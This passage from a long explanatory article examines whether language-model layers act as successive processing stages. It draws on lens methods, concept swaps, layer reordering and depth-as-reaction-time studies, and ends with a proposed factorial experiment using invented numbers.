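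Anthropic researchers ran such replacements on a larger scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They used a new method, the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the vector at layer l by a matrix J(l) and then applies the unembedding as usual. J(l) describes how a small change at layer l changes the last layer's vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves the vector unchanged.

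The Jacobian lens gives each word a direction in the residual stream. To replace one concept with another, the researchers exchange the vector's components along the two words' directions and leave the rest unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally outputs 8 as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, but it outputs 6 when the researchers exchange "spider" for "ant". On 50 two-hop prompts, such exchanges produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

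The direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", in which case the exchange would not show that the network works in steps. The researchers therefore exchanged the answers directly as well, over different ranges of layers. If exchanging "spider" had worked because its direction included "8", both exchanges should take effect at the same depth. But exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answer. This is good evidence of order because it shows when the network uses each value, not just when a lens can detect it.

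An example with English and Chinese bears on whether English intermediate words are an artefact of the unembedding. The researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they exchanged these for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". Khandelwal and Pavlick had found a similar effect when they copied a vector from a prompt about German antonyms into one about Spanish antonyms. The copied vector strongly reduced the signal for the original answer and moderately increased the signal for the Spanish antonym of the word in the German prompt. So the antonym existed in a form that did not depend on the output language, and the rest of the network could use it.

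### Ordered but overlapping

Stages must not overlap, so showing that one value comes before another is not enough to establish them. The Anthropic researchers also gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has intermediate values of 21 and 42 and a final answer of 49. They tracked the rank of each number at the last position. All three numbers began rising together about a third of the way through the network. They separated only about 71% of the way through, when 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 did so in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation.

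This looks more like McClelland's cascade model, in which later processes start on partial results, than like a series of stages. But the early climb may only mean that the model had identified that the answer would be a number, which would raise many numbers in the ranking at once. Comparing the three with irrelevant numbers of similar size would help to distinguish these explanations.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in two-hop questions, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation by layer 5. After that layer, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the position of the second relation.

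The order in which a model writes its reasoning steps need not match the order in which they occur inside the network. *MicroLens* (2026) asked the small model Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the country where a landmark stands and told it to think step by step. At the question mark, before the model had written anything, "Canberra" already ranked first from layer 25 of 34 with the Jacobian lens and from layer 27 with the logit lens. The model then wrote "Australia" before "Canberra". The landmark was outside the capital, so the lens wasn't just detecting the landmark's city.

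Newer models answer many multi-hop questions without writing any steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions correctly this way. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt as filler raised these figures to 60% and 34%. In an ordinary transformer, filler text adds positions but no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest chain of operations between question and answer. The gain must come from doing more in parallel, perhaps by retrieving the same facts at several positions. If so, models can do a good deal of work in parallel even when a question requires facts in a fixed order.

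### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Barez and colleagues caution that information a lens can decode may play no causal role in the prediction, because the unembedding and a later layer may respond to different directions in the vector. In a simplified network with two dimensions, for example, the unembedding might detect "Texas" along the first dimension, while a later layer reads the state along the second. The vector (3, 0) would then decode as "Texas" but give the later layer no information about the state. The logit lens would show nothing for the vector (0, 3), even though the later layer could read the state from it.

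The Anthropic researchers found both cases when they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and set it various tasks. The Jacobian lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The swap had no effect when the model had to continue the passage. It still wrote fluent Spanish, so it didn't depend on the word for that task, even though the word was readable.

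For the opposite case, the researchers used text with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to track the number of characters in the line, and Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer. The model therefore had the count in both tasks, but in the first it used a form that the lens could not detect.

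*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the same gap for function vectors, which can make a model perform a task without examples. In one Llama model, adding such a vector produced the right capital city 88% of the time, but the logit lens had the right city among its top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time. Function vectors worked best when added in layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable only in layers 28 to 32. The gap is possible because a vector that starts an operation doesn't have to resemble the operation's result.

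The missing director in Khandelwal and Pavlick's film task could be a case of this kind. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that if a network computes in serial steps, the intermediate values should be somewhere in the residual stream, because layers can communicate only through it. That is a reason to keep looking for the director, but it may not be stored in a form that favours the token "Martin". Khandelwal and Pavlick found that copying vectors between tasks generally had less effect on questions without a readable intermediate value, which supports their direct mechanism. But they chose the layer and position to copy from using questions where the value was readable, so they could have missed a value stored elsewhere.

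To test how much models rely on what the Jacobian lens can read, the Anthropic researchers separately estimated the direction that represents each intermediate concept, then split it into a readable part, which the lens can detect, and a remainder. The readable part typically made up only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. Exchanging it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers exchanged the remainder but held the readable part at its normal value, the figure fell to 6%. In these models and for this kind of question, then, the answers depended mostly on the readable part. That may not hold for older models or other lenses.

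### When a value appears depends on the lens

The tuned lens is another attempt to correct the logit lens. For each layer, researchers train a linear map that brings the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They found that the logit lens had a systematic error of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, much larger than the tuned lens's error.

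Correcting the lens can shift where an operation appears by several layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to its opposite, "worst". The operation appeared only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but became visible six layers earlier when the tuned lens was used on the same model.

When lenses find an answer at different layers, the earlier layer isn't necessarily the right one. The tuned lens learns to match the final prediction, so it can skip to the final answer and hide the steps before it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), however, describes the logit lens's top predictions in early layers as hard to trust. The Jacobian lens may not work equally well in every model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports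 that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

These differences matter most for claims about order. If a lens detects countries more easily than cities, "Australia" will seem to come before "Canberra" even if the network produces both at once, and a lens with the opposite bias could make "Canberra" seem to come first. Researchers could check for this with one-step questions, measuring how early the lens detects "Australia" when the network is asked for a landmark's country and "Canberra" when it is asked for Australia's capital. They could infer much about the order of the steps only if the gap between the two words in the two-hop question differed clearly from the gap in the one-step questions.

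## Changing the order and timing of layers

With a small change to the program, a researcher can make a network run layer 16 before layer 15, but no one can make a person choose a response before identifying the stimulus. If layer 16 depends on layer 15's finished result, reversing their order should make the network's answers worse.

### Swapping two layers or running them in parallel

Let f(x) and g(x) be what two neighbouring layers add to the residual stream x. In the normal order, the stream afterwards is

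x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

If the two layers change places, it is

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)),

and if both work in parallel from the same input, it is

x + f(x) + g(x).

The parallel version changes only the input to g, which no longer includes f's output. If the result stays the same, the second layer did not need the first. A swap also adds g's output to f's input, so it tests whether either layer depends on the other. Suppose x is 3, f adds a copy of its input, and g adds 1. The normal and parallel versions both give 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The swapped version gives 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 because f now receives 4 instead of 3, even though g never needed f's output.

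### Rearranging the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made such changes to many layers at once. They used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older model with 24 layers that fills in missing words. They left the first and last layers alone and changed a growing group around the middle, without retraining Llama to adapt to the new arrangement. BERT's standard test procedure includes some retraining. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

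1. running the middle layers in parallel, averaging their outputs, and feeding the average back in for three rounds
2. running them in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them in parallel once
5. skipping them
6. replacing each of them with a copy of the centre layer

Running the layers in the wrong order therefore did less harm than removing them. The layers were not interchangeable, because replacing them with copies of one layer did more harm than removing them. Order also mattered somewhat. Reversing the layers, which leaves no pair in its original order, did more damage than shuffling them randomly, which preserves the order of half the pairs on average.

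The averaging makes the parallel results harder to interpret. With ten layers, the average of x + f1(x), x + f2(x) and so on contains only a tenth of what each layer would normally add. Further rounds restore some of what the averaging removed, which may be why looping helped and why the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, added the outputs instead of averaging them. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama 2 7B normally scored 6.2. Shuffling ten layers from layer 15 onwards raised this to 9.1, and running ten layers from layer 17 onwards in parallel raised it to 9.3. These increases of about half are real losses, but the model should have failed completely if the ten layers had formed a strict chain of steps.

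They also ran neighbouring layers in parallel pairs, with the pairs still in their normal order. These are the accuracies of Llama 2 7B in percent:

| Layers run in pairs | MMLU | ARC Challenge | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.8 | 52.0 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 80.1 |
| 10 | 46.3 | 50.9 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| 14 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 73.4 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| 16 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
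| 18 | 35.2 | 44.9 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and ARC Challenge contains school science questions. The other three test everyday knowledge, for example by asking which continuation of a story is most plausible. Guessing gives 25% on both MMLU and HellaSwag. With 18 layers in pairs, the model lost about half of its margin over guessing on MMLU and less than a tenth on HellaSwag. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost more. With 16 of its 28 layers in pairs, its score fell from 56.1% to 31.1% on MMLU and from 75.6% to 64.1% on HellaSwag.

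### Which tasks depend on order

Sun and colleagues found that performance fell most steeply on ARC and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They conclude that layer order matters more for mathematics and reasoning than for tasks that mainly require knowing what words mean. In one example, Llama2-7B with its middle layers run in parallel set up a shopping problem correctly but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142.

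But scores on the same benchmarks also fell most steeply when layers were skipped, which leaves the remaining layers in order, so mathematics may be easy to disrupt in any way. A solution to a word problem runs to many tokens, and small errors accumulate. If each of 100 tokens is right 99% of the time, the whole solution is right only 37% of the time. Better evidence would be one task where reordering a set of layers does more damage than skipping it, and another where skipping does more damage. One result suggests such a pattern, since running the layers in parallel caused only a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K.

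### Stages that span several layers

If a model still works after its layers are shuffled, those layers do not each need the previous layer's finished result. They may still belong to stages, because a stage can consist of several layers. Suppose that layers 11 to 15 each contribute a fifth of the evidence for "slow", and layers 16 to 20 then capitalise it. Shuffling the layers within either group does no harm. Only one of the nine pairs of neighbouring layers, 15 and 16, spans the boundary between the groups. Swapping those two leaves one capitalising layer with only four fifths of the evidence, and the model may well still give the right answer. To test for the boundary, a researcher would have to swap the two whole groups and compare the damage with that from equally large moves within each group.

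The pairing experiments suggest that the broad order of layers matters more than the order of neighbours. When Calvo González and colleagues ran layers 4 to 29 of Llama 2 7B as 13 successive pairs, perplexity was 9.1, the same as when they shuffled ten layers. Groups of three worked less well. Stages made of several layers would explain this, but so would a cascade in which the work changes gradually from layer to layer without boundaries.

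Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and in the middle layers a swap did less harm than a deletion. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic, which matches the earlier layer deletions in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, where only the first layer was crucial. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia models.

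From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four "stages of inference". Early layers assemble fragments into words and names (detokenisation), and the next layers build features of the context. From about the middle of the network, many components jointly promote likely next tokens, and the last layers suppress unsuitable ones. They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that more than one can occur at the same time. The four are therefore not stages in Sternberg's sense, though they may well be distinct processes.

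Moving whole layers also leaves the order of steps inside each layer unchanged. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that detokenisation in twelve language models takes place mostly in the first 6 to 30% of layers. It begins within layer 1, where a few attention heads bring a signal from the preceding fragment to the last fragment of the word, and the MLP block then combines the two.

Some layered networks do not tolerate reordering well. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes counterparts of the four stages in tabular foundation models, which predict missing values in tables. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested one such model on 60 datasets and found that average accuracy fell from 80.6% with the layers in their learned order to 65.0% when they were shuffled and 68.2% when they were reversed.

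### Harder questions do not use later layers

If a model solves a problem one step per group of layers, longer problems should need more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. The change was considerable when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half, although the second-half layers mattered just as much for the next token. In the notation above, g(x + f(x)) is close to g(x) for the second-half layers, so they mostly do not depend on one another's output. These layers also had almost no effect on later tokens.

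They then calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later positions. The score did not increase with the difficulty of mathematical problems or with the number of hops in questions from MQuAKE, though they used only 20 examples for each level. Together with layer-order inversion, this is evidence against the view that a model works through the hops one at a time. But a step in the upper layers of the last position may affect only the next token, in which case the depth score would not reflect it.

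In another test, Csordás and colleagues erased the vector at one token at a time and found that every number in an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. They infer that the model does not combine intermediate results. However, attention could copy all the numbers to the last position by the middle layers, and the model could then calculate there step by step. As with masking, the network may use information at a later layer than the one where a position reads it. Small transformers trained only on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so fixed depth is not inevitable.

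Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated where each model stops building new features and begins to refine its prediction. One measure of this effective depth is the layer at which outputs typically switch from opposing what is already in the residual stream to reinforcing it. In the largest base model, with 64 layers, this was layer 43 for everyday reasoning and layer 46 for both school mathematics and competition problems. The fraction of layers used changed little with model size or with training for long written reasoning.

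Effective depth hardly responds to difficulty, which makes it a poor substitute for reaction time in networks. It also depends on how it is measured. A second measure, based on the logit lens, put the transition in the same model at layers 60, 57 and 59. In one of the small models, this measure gave layer 20 for everyday reasoning, layer 1 for school mathematics and layer 24 for competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

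### Repeating layers and choosing their order

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, found that skipping some layers and repeating others, in a different combination for each input, could improve a trained model. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, tried this with seven models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. The largest gain was on abstract puzzles, where a weak model with 7 billion parameters solved 27% with its layers in the standard order and 43% with a new sequence fitted to each puzzle's two or three examples. Qwen3-8B, which already solved 73%, did slightly worse with new sequences.

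The helpful sequences nearly always repeated a short block of early or middle layers once. Štefánik and colleagues also compared 419 pairs of successful and unsuccessful sequences for the same problems, matched for the number of layers run and repeated. In 69% of the pairs, the unsuccessful sequence left the final vector pointing further from the directions it normally takes. A layer may therefore fail in a new order because its input is unlike its training inputs, even if it didn't need the result of the layer that normally precedes it. This possibility makes damage from reordering weaker evidence that one layer depends on another.

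Looped transformers repeat layers, so the same layers carry out several processes. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that each pass through the loop often goes through stages like those of an entire ordinary network. But in three of the four models they studied, each layer's output vector soon became nearly the same from one pass to the next. Further passes then add little, so researchers cannot infer how many steps the model took from the number of passes.

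The order of layers can also determine the method a network uses. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a model in which a small router chooses the next layer from a shared set. They trained it to solve sudoku puzzles and mazes, using five strategies for each. When they made it follow the sequence of layers typical of one strategy, it used that strategy nearly 100% of the time. The sequence also fixed which layers ran and how strongly each contributed, so the order may not account for the whole effect.

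### A race between token positions

In all these experiments, each layer works on every position of the prompt at once. This can cause timing problems even when the layers run in their normal order. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) describe a prompt in which John is off to fish and walks to "the bank", followed by a question about whether he can use a cash machine. To answer, a model has to work out at the word "bank" that this is a river bank, and move that information to the tokens of the question. Both processes run at the same time, in the same layers. If the model moves information from "bank" before it has worked out the word's meaning, it may answer as if John were at a financial institution. Lepori and colleagues call this a race condition, the computing term for parallel operations that give the right result only if they finish in a particular order.

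Here is how the example might go in a model with 42 layers (the exact layers are invented):

| Layers | At "bank" | At the final question mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Information about fishing arrives | Information about the question arrives |
| 9–20 | The vector represents a river bank | Attention reads from "bank" |
| 21–42 | Further changes don't affect the answer | The answer "No" takes shape |

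The question tokens take in information about the subject during a critical window, layers 9 to 20. If irrelevant sentences delay the work of resolving "bank" until layer 16, the question mark takes in an unclear or wrong meaning for eight of those twelve layers. In a stage model, the second operation starts when the first is complete, but here it starts at a certain layer whether or not the first has finished. The usual order depends on timing that training makes likely but does not guarantee.

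Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly in Gemma-2-9b with questions about ambiguous words, renamed capital cities and the gender of people in various professions. They scored questions in pairs, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", so guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Adding up to five irrelevant sentences made the model much less accurate. For the internal measurements, they looked for prompts that the model got right about half the time. They found these for words (50%) and capitals (49%), but the model got 85% of the gender pairs right.

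Attention from the question to the subject was greatest in the middle layers. With the logit lens, right and wrong answers became distinguishable at about layer 20. These are correlations, so the researchers also blocked attention in groups of five layers. Accuracy fell when they blocked attention to the sentence with the clue, such as the one about fishing, and rose when they blocked attention to the irrelevant sentences. Both effects disappeared about halfway through the network. In the smaller Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers, they ended at about layer 10.

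To test whether processing at the subject came too late, the researchers copied the subject's vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. This raised accuracy on ambiguous words by more than 30 percentage points. But the copied vector also went through some layers twice, so the gain might have come from extra processing. To check, they repeated the experiment, holding the vector constant from the earlier layer to the later one. The gain was similar, which suggests that the right meaning was available but arrived too late.

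The figure of 30 points is generous, because many combinations of layers were tried for each pair of questions and a pair counted as a success if any of them worked. No single combination did as well. Adding random noise instead, also with many attempts, helped only slightly. The copied vector is also less likely to contain the final answer already than in multi-hop questions, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "bank" therefore can't contain information about a question that comes later.

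*MicroLens* found a similar limit in a question about a country's capital. Replacing the vector at "Russia" with the one from a prompt about Japan made the model answer "Tokyo" at any layer up to 21, but from layer 22 onwards it still answered "Moscow". By then, later positions already had the information needed for the answer. The range of layers where a swap works can also be narrow. In a prompt that asked for the opposite of "undue", swapping in "rural" produced "urban" only at layers 18 to 20.

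Anyone who claims that one operation precedes another therefore has to specify the positions being compared. The statement "the model identifies the bank before it answers" can be true when "bank" is compared with the question mark, even though the model computes at both positions in every layer. Yang and colleagues decoded only the last position, but their masks hid the examples from the query word and all later positions. The model might find the antonym at the word "fast" in layers 10 to 14 while the last position receives the capitalisation rule from the examples. If attention then brings "slow" to the last position at layer 16 and the capital letter follows at layer 20, the lens will show two steps in order, although the work on them overlapped.

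## Applying factorial designs to a network

Sternberg's additive factors method requires a measure that rises when an operation becomes harder. Computing time doesn't work as that measure in an ordinary transformer, but the layer at which the answer becomes readable varies between inputs, and several research groups now treat that layer as a counterpart of reaction time.

### Depth as a measure of time

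Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied 18 language models and two vision models in six domains. In most of their tasks, some of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for example, but Chicago is better known. Using the logit lens, they calculated at each layer l

Δ(l) = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer).

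Their "time to decision" is the first layer from which Δ(l) stays at zero or above. If the lens ranks Chicago above Springfield up to layer 20 and below it from layer 21 onwards, the time to decision is 21.

Decisions generally came later when there was a tempting wrong answer. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the lens ranked the tempting city above the real capital in the middle layers and reversed that order only afterwards. The tempting city ranked higher throughout GPT-2, while the capital ranked higher throughout the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

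Hu, Lepori and Franke had human data for five of the domains, including naming capitals, classifying animals and recognising objects in distorted images. Measures of how the prediction develops across the layers improved their forecasts of people's accuracy and response times, compared with using the last layer alone. However, many of the individual correlations were near zero, and larger models did not always match people better.

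Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) found a stronger relation in a vision study, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. They showed people three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of another object, and asked for the odd one out. They gave the same images to VGGT, a transformer trained to estimate depth and camera positions from photographs. The "solution layer" was the first of its 24 layers at which the right image could be identified from the model's internal vectors, and still could be in every later layer. People took about 31 milliseconds longer to answer for each additional layer up to the solution layer (r = 0.796).

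That correlation is between averages of many trials. The published statistics imply 19 such averages, and averaging removes most of the variation that the solution layer can't predict. VGGT's confidence also predicts how well people do. After controlling for confidence, Bonnen and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.159 between solution layer and reaction time. The p-value implies that this figure comes from about 1,500 data points, presumably single trials, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.796. The solution layer accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in reaction time that confidence leaves unexplained.

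Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, applied a similar idea to reading. They measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it, after every layer. If s(i) is the surprisal after layer i of L layers, the word's resolution depth is

D = Σi [(i − ½)/L]·|s(i) − s(i−1)| / Σi |s(i) − s(i−1)|.

D is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change. In a network with four layers, a surprisal that goes 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 has a D of 0.31. One that goes 10, 9, 8, 3, 2 has a D of 0.56, although it starts and ends at the same values.

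In eight collections of English reading data, people spent longer on words with a high D than on equally surprising words with a low D. Adding D improved predictions of reading time slightly, about a third as much as adding the model's uncertainty about the next word, and the improvement varied between collections. In seven of the eight, D predicted reading times better than a version of D that Riccio and Maturo calculated with the layers in random order, so the order of the layers seems to matter.

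Other networks have a more literal kind of time. Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, computes an internal timestep for each token. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports that these timesteps predict reading times, though with an R² of at most 0.22. Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, built an image classifier that runs the same layers five times and learns how much weight to give each round's answer. It relied more on later rounds when something covered part of the image. Like people, it was fastest on cars and slowest on deer.

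Butkus and colleagues also found that networks with a few wide layers could be as accurate as networks with many narrow ones. A researcher comparing two networks therefore can't assume that ten layers do the same amount of processing in both.

### What a match with human times leaves open

Suppose that each image has a difficulty d between 0 and 10. People respond after 3,000 + 100d milliseconds, and a network reaches the answer at layer 8 + d. Response time and layer are then perfectly correlated, with 100 milliseconds for each additional layer. Yet the people and the network might each use a single process that takes longer with harder images. The slope only relates two measures of difficulty, so the 31 milliseconds in the vision study are not the duration of a mental step corresponding to a layer.

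Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that shared difficulty may explain their result. People took three to four seconds and could move their eyes over the images, while the network processed them in a single pass.

Even if processing has two stages, variation between items can make them hard to separate. When the task is to find a word's antonym and then translate it, a rare antonym may be hard both to find and to translate, so both stages would take longer on the same items. To separate the stages, an experimenter has to vary the difficulty of finding the antonym independently of the difficulty of translating it.

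### A proposed experiment with antonyms and translations

Few if any published experiments seem to have applied a factorial design to a network and checked whether the effects on depth add. The design below is a proposal with invented numbers. The model has to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, so given "hot", it would go through "cold" to "frío". I chose this task because Khandelwal and Pavlick could usually read the English antonym in the model before the Spanish word.

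Factor F is how hard the antonym is to find, and factor G is how hard it is to translate. To choose the words, the researcher could first give the model each subtask on its own. An item is hard on F if the antonym appears late when the model only has to find it, and hard on G if the Spanish word appears late when the model only has to translate. The researcher then forms four groups of items and records the layers at which the antonym and the Spanish word appear in the full task:

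| | Antonym appears | Remaining gap | Spanish word appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Only the translation hard | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Only the antonym hard | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Both hard | 15 | 8 | 23 |

F changes the layer of the antonym but not the gap, and G does the reverse. Separate modifiability requires this pattern, and the two measures behave as pure measures. The layer of the Spanish word is a composite measure, and the effects of F and G on it add, since (23 − 20) − (20 − 17) = 0. The readable antonym has the same role here as the brain signal in the experiment by Smulders and colleagues.

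Because the gap is a difference, an error in locating the antonym shifts the two pure measures in opposite directions. If the lens detects hard antonyms two layers late, F will seem to shorten the gap by two layers. The researcher could estimate this error with the antonym-only task or try several lenses.

### What overlapping or direct computation would predict

The model might instead compute the answer's meaning and its Spanish form in parallel, and need both to produce the Spanish word. Suppose each is ready at layer 17 if easy and at layer 20 if hard. The word then appears at layer 17 if both are easy and at layer 20 otherwise. The first three groups give the same results as under the stage account, so only the group with both difficulties distinguishes the two accounts.

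A cascade is much harder to exclude. In McClelland's equations, with layers in place of milliseconds, suppose that both processes start at layer 4 and that a word becomes readable at 80% of its final activation. Let the antonym process have a time constant of 5 layers, or 6.9 if it is hard, and the translation process one of 3.7, or 5.7 if it is hard. The Spanish word would then appear at these layers:

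| Account | Both easy | Only antonym hard | Only translation hard | Both hard | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive stages | 17 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 0 |
| Parallel, both needed | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −3 |
| Cascade | 17.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

Rounded to the nearest layer, the antonym also appears at layers 12 and 15 in this cascade, so the whole pattern matches the one stages produce. But when an easy antonym becomes readable, an easy translation has already reached about 55% of its final activation. A positive result would therefore be evidence of two distinct processes, but it wouldn't show that one ends before the other begins. To look for overlap, the researcher could check whether the logit of "frío" rises more than those of other Spanish words before "cold" appears, which shouldn't happen if the two processes are stages.

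If the model goes directly from "hot" to "frío", the English antonym "cold" may never become readable, or may be only a by-product. The clearest sign of this would be F delaying the antonym from layer 12 to layer 15 while the Spanish word stayed at layer 17. But F could also make the direct route harder and so delay the Spanish word, and the effects of F and G on a single operation could happen to add. The answer's layer alone would therefore not show whether the model used the antonym. The researcher would also need to change the antonym inside the network and see whether the Spanish word changes with it.

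### Too few layers

People can take another second over a hard trial, but a transformer has to answer after its last layer. This limit can create a false interaction. Suppose that a network has 28 layers, and that the number of layers an item needs varies evenly within each group, up to 8 above or below the group's average. When both subtasks are hard, items need between 15 and 31 layers, with an average of 23. The model fails on the items that need more than 28, and the researcher excludes them, which lowers the average to 21.5. The other three groups lose no items, so the measured interaction is −1.5 layers even though the operations are successive stages.

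To avoid this, the researcher could choose items that the model solves well before the last layer, or analyse the errors as well. The measure can also compress the results into a narrow range of layers. Riccio and Maturo considered recording the layer by which a word's surprisal has completed 90% of its total change. Depending on the model, this layer was in the top fifth of the network for 60 to 89% of words. They used D instead because its values spread over the middle of the network. But D averages over the whole course of a prediction, so it can't show when one operation ends.

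### Logits, probabilities and layers

A researcher who wants to avoid the problem of counting layers could measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer at the end. The result may then depend on the scale. Here are invented differences between the logits of the right answer and one rival, with the corresponding probabilities of the right answer if these are the only two candidates:

| | Easy translation | Hard translation |
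|---|---|---|
| Easy antonym | 4 (98%) | 2 (88%) |
| Hard antonym | 2 (88%) | 0 (50%) |

A hard antonym lowers the logit difference by 2 in both columns, so the effects add on the logit scale. For the same outputs, it lowers the probability by 10 percentage points when the translation is easy and by 38 when it is hard, which is a large interaction.

One reason to prefer logits is that blocks add their outputs to the residual stream and the unembedding is linear, so apart from normalisation, their contributions to a logit difference add. The measure Δ(l) that Hu, Lepori and Franke used is on this scale, since the difference between two answers' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. But as with joint removals of components, additive effects on logits would suggest contributions made in parallel, not successive operations.

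Pachella argued against rescaling reaction times because operations take up real time. This argument does not carry over to layers, which do not necessarily do equal amounts of work. If each layer after the twentieth does half as much as the earlier ones, the answers in the proposed experiment arrive after 17, 20, 20 and 21.5 units of work, and the interaction is −1.5. An interaction that such a change of units could remove is weak evidence against stages. An interaction in which the effect reverses, so that a hard antonym delays easy translations but speeds up hard ones, would remain under any rescaling that keeps the layers in order.

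### Factors that change the task

A harder antonym might make the model use a different method. Changing the number to add may have had this effect in Khandelwal and Pavlick's arithmetic tasks. If the model goes through English for common words but directly to Spanish for others, F changes which operations the model performs, and the experiment compares two different tasks. The researcher should at least check that the English antonym is readable equally often in all four groups. Using three or four levels of difficulty would also help reveal a sudden change of method.

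The two factors are not naturally independent either, because both concern the antonym. Antonyms from the group that is hard on F should be no harder than the others in the translation-only task. The researcher also has to match the groups on properties such as word frequency and the number of tokens in the Spanish word.

A reaction-time experiment can show the same digit with and without dots, but "hot" can't have an easy antonym in one condition and a hard one in another. One remedy is to make F a misspelling of the input and G the target language, with Spanish as the easy level and a language the model knows less well as the hard one, so that every word could appear in all four conditions. But misspelling might slow reading the word and not finding its antonym, and changing the language is close to changing the task.

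### Words instead of trials

People respond at slightly different speeds each time they see the same stimulus. A network with fixed weights produces essentially the same internal values each time it processes the same prompt, so repeating a prompt adds no information. Varying the solved examples in the prompt shows how much the result for a word depends on them, but most of the variation in the results will be between words.

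This affects the tests that use variances or whole distributions of reaction times. Variance over trials with one stimulus reflects how much the duration of an operation fluctuates, while variance over words reflects how much the words differ. In the second case, the variances of two stages would add only if words with slow antonym searches were no more likely than other words to have slow translations.

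It also limits precision. The antonym dataset that Khandelwal and Pavlick used has 2,398 items, so each group could have at most about 600, and fewer after removing those the model gets wrong. If the answer's layer has a standard deviation of 4 within each group, the standard error of each mean is 0.16 layers and that of the interaction is 0.33. Sternberg's rough 10% rule would allow an interaction of about 0.3 layers here, so even the whole dataset would be barely large enough.

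### Swapping one variable between two inputs

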